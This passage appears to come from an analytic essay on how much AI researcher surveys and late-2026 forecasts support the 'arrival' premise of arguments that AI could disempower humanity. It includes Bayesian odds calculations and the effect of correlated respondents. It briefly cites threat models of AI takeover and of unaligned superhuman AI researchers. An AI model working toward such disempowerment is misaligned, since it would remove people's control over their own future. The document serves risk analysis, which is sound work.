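Using the question about occupations instead of the one about tasks halves the estimated risk of catastrophe, but someone alarmed by a 5% chance would hardly ignore a 2.4% chance. The highest and lowest median answers, 90% and 10% by 2073, would give risks of about 7% and 0.8%. The lower figure might change a reader's mind about how urgent the problem is.

Even if arrival were certain, Carlsmith's result would rise by only about half. His later estimate of more than 10% therefore probably also reflects changed views about other premises, or about routes to catastrophe that the six premises leave out.

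The result changes in proportion only if the other five probabilities stay the same, and the date of arrival may affect them. On the HLMI curve, about four-fifths of the chance of arrival by 2070 falls before 2047. Carlsmith gives the third premise only 40% partly because 50 years is a long time for researchers to learn how to make AI safe. Someone who adopts the HLMI curve should expect researchers to have less time and probably raise that figure. Carlsmith also warns that people judging the later premises may not fully imagine the earlier ones being true, and so may treat the premises as less connected than they are.

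In Dung's probabilistic reading, readers multiply the probabilities of five premises in the same way, with a deadline of 2100. The fifth is nearly certain by definition, so the product exceeds 50% only if the other four average about 84%. If the arrival figure is 77%, the remaining three must average about 87%. If the arrival figure is instead the 45% for full automation, the product can't reach 50% even if every later premise is certain.

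A much weaker arrival premise is enough for a modest conclusion. A reader who gives even odds to each of the second, third and fourth premises gets about a 10% chance of disempowerment with the HLMI or pooled figure, and about 6% with the figure for full automation. But Dung's stated conclusion is that humanity will be disempowered. For that to be 95% likely, the probabilities of the first four premises would have to average almost 99%, and no survey of AI researchers has produced an arrival figure close to that.

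### How far the answers should move a reader

These calculations use the survey figure as the reader's own probability. That may suit someone with no view about AI, but a reader who already has one should treat the survey as evidence and ask how much to revise it. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities, gives the answer in terms of odds:

odds of early arrival after the survey = odds before × P(answers | early) / P(answers | late)

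"Early" can mean arrival by 2050 and "late" anything after that, including never. The fraction is the likelihood ratio, which measures how many times more probable the researchers' answers are if arrival is early than if it is late. If they would have answered the same way in either case, the ratio is 1 and the survey gives no evidence for early or late arrival, however many people took part.

Suppose a reader starts with a 30% probability of early arrival, or odds of 3 to 7. If researchers would give such optimistic answers 60% of the time when arrival is early and 40% of the time when it is late, the ratio of the two percentages is 1.5. Multiplying the odds by that ratio gives 4.5 to 7, or a probability of 39%. If the percentages are 80% and 20%, the ratio is 4 and the probability rises to 63%. The ratio would have to be above about 2.3 to make early arrival more likely than not, and about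 44 to make it 95% likely.

Researchers know the technology and have changed their forecasts in response to real progress, which suggests a ratio above 1. But question wording alone can make their answers look optimistic or pessimistic, and they may tend to place human-level AI comfortably far in the future whatever year they are asked. So for a date decades away, a ratio of 1.5 seems easier to defend than 4. The ratio could even be below 1, since if the breakthrough were really close, one might expect researchers to give it more than a 50% chance.

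The large number of respondents strengthens the evidence less than it seems to, because their answers are not independent. Researchers read the same papers and use the same systems, so if the public evidence is misleading, it misleads most of them in the same direction. Treating the answers as independent would give absurd results even if each one were very weak evidence. If each of the 1,714 answers to the HLMI question favoured early arrival by a likelihood ratio of just 1.01, the ratios would multiply to about 25 million and turn the reader's 30% into near certainty.

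A standard formula shows how much this matters. If the errors of any two respondents have a correlation of ρ, the average of n answers is as accurate as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.2, 1,714 answers are worth about 5 independent ones, and with 0.05 they are worth about 20. Nobody can measure the correlation for HLMI forecasts before the outcome is known. But with any substantial correlation, a survey ten times as large would measure researchers' opinion more precisely and be hardly any better as evidence of the date.

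### What the surveys are worth as evidence

Grace and colleagues write that researchers' predictions can be "one important piece of the puzzle" but should not be treated as a reliable guide to the truth. They recommend combining these predictions with other noisy methods, such as extrapolating trends, studying similar past events, applying economic models and consulting professional forecasters.

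Those methods disagree at least as much as the survey questions do. Grace and colleagues list several formal models of when general or transformative AI will arrive. The median is 2052 for Cotra's model, 2064 for one based on simulating a whole brain, and after 3000 for one based on the insights still missing. Forecasts that rely on judgment are closer together, with medians from 2031 to 2060. Anyone who rejects the survey because its answers vary would have to reject most of these models too.

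One reader of the 2022 results thought that people who already follow AI closely can learn little from such surveys about when advanced AI will arrive, but a lot about what researchers believe. This fits the point about shared evidence, since someone who has studied the trends gains little from hearing that others have seen them too. A philosopher who can't assess the trends, however, may have nothing better than the researchers' opinion. Both views of the survey can be right, because its value depends on what the reader already knows.

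A stronger position is that the surveys shift the burden of proof. Someone who gives advanced AI a 1% chance of arriving this century should explain why the researchers' combined forecasts give it 45% or more. This demand is fair and resembles Carlsmith's objection to very low estimates. But it applies equally to people who are sure that advanced AI will arrive by 2030, since the HLMI forecast doesn't reach 20% until 2031. A sceptic can also partly meet it by pointing to the effects of wording. And it doesn't show that arrival is more likely than not, because a sceptic who says 30% is not making an extreme claim.

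The opposite extreme is to hold that the surveys are too unreliable to use at all. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* points out that experts cannot yet have a track record of predicting AGI, so it is hard to know how far to trust their probabilities. Grace and colleagues themselves accept that wording effects suggest even combined answers are not an accurate guide.

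The lack of a track record is a problem for every method of predicting when AGI will arrive, including trend extrapolation. Readers who discard the survey would still have to get a probability from one of those methods or from their own intuition. The objection is strongest against using the survey to decide whether the probability of arrival by 2050 is above or below 50%, because a change of wording can reverse the answer. It is much weaker against the claim that HLMI has at least a 10% chance of arriving by the 2060s, which most respondents accepted with either wording.

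### What a 2023 survey adds in late 2026

The 2023 respondents answered before three years of rapid progress, and some forecasters who have followed that progress now expect advanced AI much sooner. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) gives new forecasts from the AI Futures Project. The forecasters all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather do its research with AI alone than with the best human researchers and no AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reports that experts think superintelligent AI may arrive as early as 2027.

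The closest milestone in ESPAI is the full automation of an AI researcher's job, which the 2023 respondents didn't consider 50% likely until after 2050. But Grace and colleagues found that, with the fixed-probabilities wording, the time until a 50% chance of this milestone had shortened by about 22 years since 2022. A survey held now might well show another large change.

The new forecasts rest mainly on evidence about AI progress itself. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic is making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculate from this that AI is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up this large by November was under 4% in even the most aggressive of their model forecasts. Their simple extrapolations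 now place the arrival of the superhuman AI researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028.

Recent experience gives some reason to take early dates seriously. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that AI experts did better than superforecasters but still expected too little progress. The leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, but only slightly. He estimates that what they expected within six months tended to take six to eighteen months.

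The AI Futures Project's record is mixed. Its 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, described a rapid rise to superintelligence during 2027. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised the estimate to about 75%. The group's dates also change quickly. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. Frequent revision is reasonable when new evidence keeps arriving, but it means the November dates may not last.

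The forecasters who shortened their timelines in November did not do so independently either. Lifland and colleagues call METR's report the biggest single influence on their new forecasts. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes many people revising their dates in response to the same report. It discusses the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who sees a potential AI takeover within 6 to 12 months, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who now expects superintelligence by 2030. It also notes many sceptics. If METR's estimate is wrong, several of these forecasts will probably be wrong too.

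The 2023 survey adds almost nothing about the date for a reader who can judge the new evidence. Its respondents couldn't consider that evidence, so their low probabilities for the late 2020s are hardly a reason to reject it. The survey is more useful to a reader who can't judge the evidence and sees a small group of forecasters announcing that AI will transform the world next year. It shows that a much larger group, few of whose members had a special interest in the question, spread their forecasts over many decades. The expert panel of spring 2026 also spread its forecasts over many decades, though it too answered before METR's report.

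The weaker versions of the arrival premise can now be supported without the survey. Suppose a reader thinks there is a one in five chance that the AI Futures Project's reasoning is sound, and takes the middle of the range of probabilities it gives for AI that can do all white-collar work before 2028. The reader then has a 10% chance of such AI within about a year, even if they count every other route to early arrival as impossible. Such AI would outperform people in research and strategy, so it would probably count as powerful AI in Dung's sense.

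Early arrival would also affect the other premises of a disempowerment argument. Lifland and colleagues think AI companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher. If they are right, Carlsmith's 40% for the third premise should be higher, and raising it could increase the argument's overall probability more than certainty about arrival would. If 2027 passes without such a system, their forecast will have failed, but a premise that advanced AI will arrive by 2070 or 2100 will have lost very little support.
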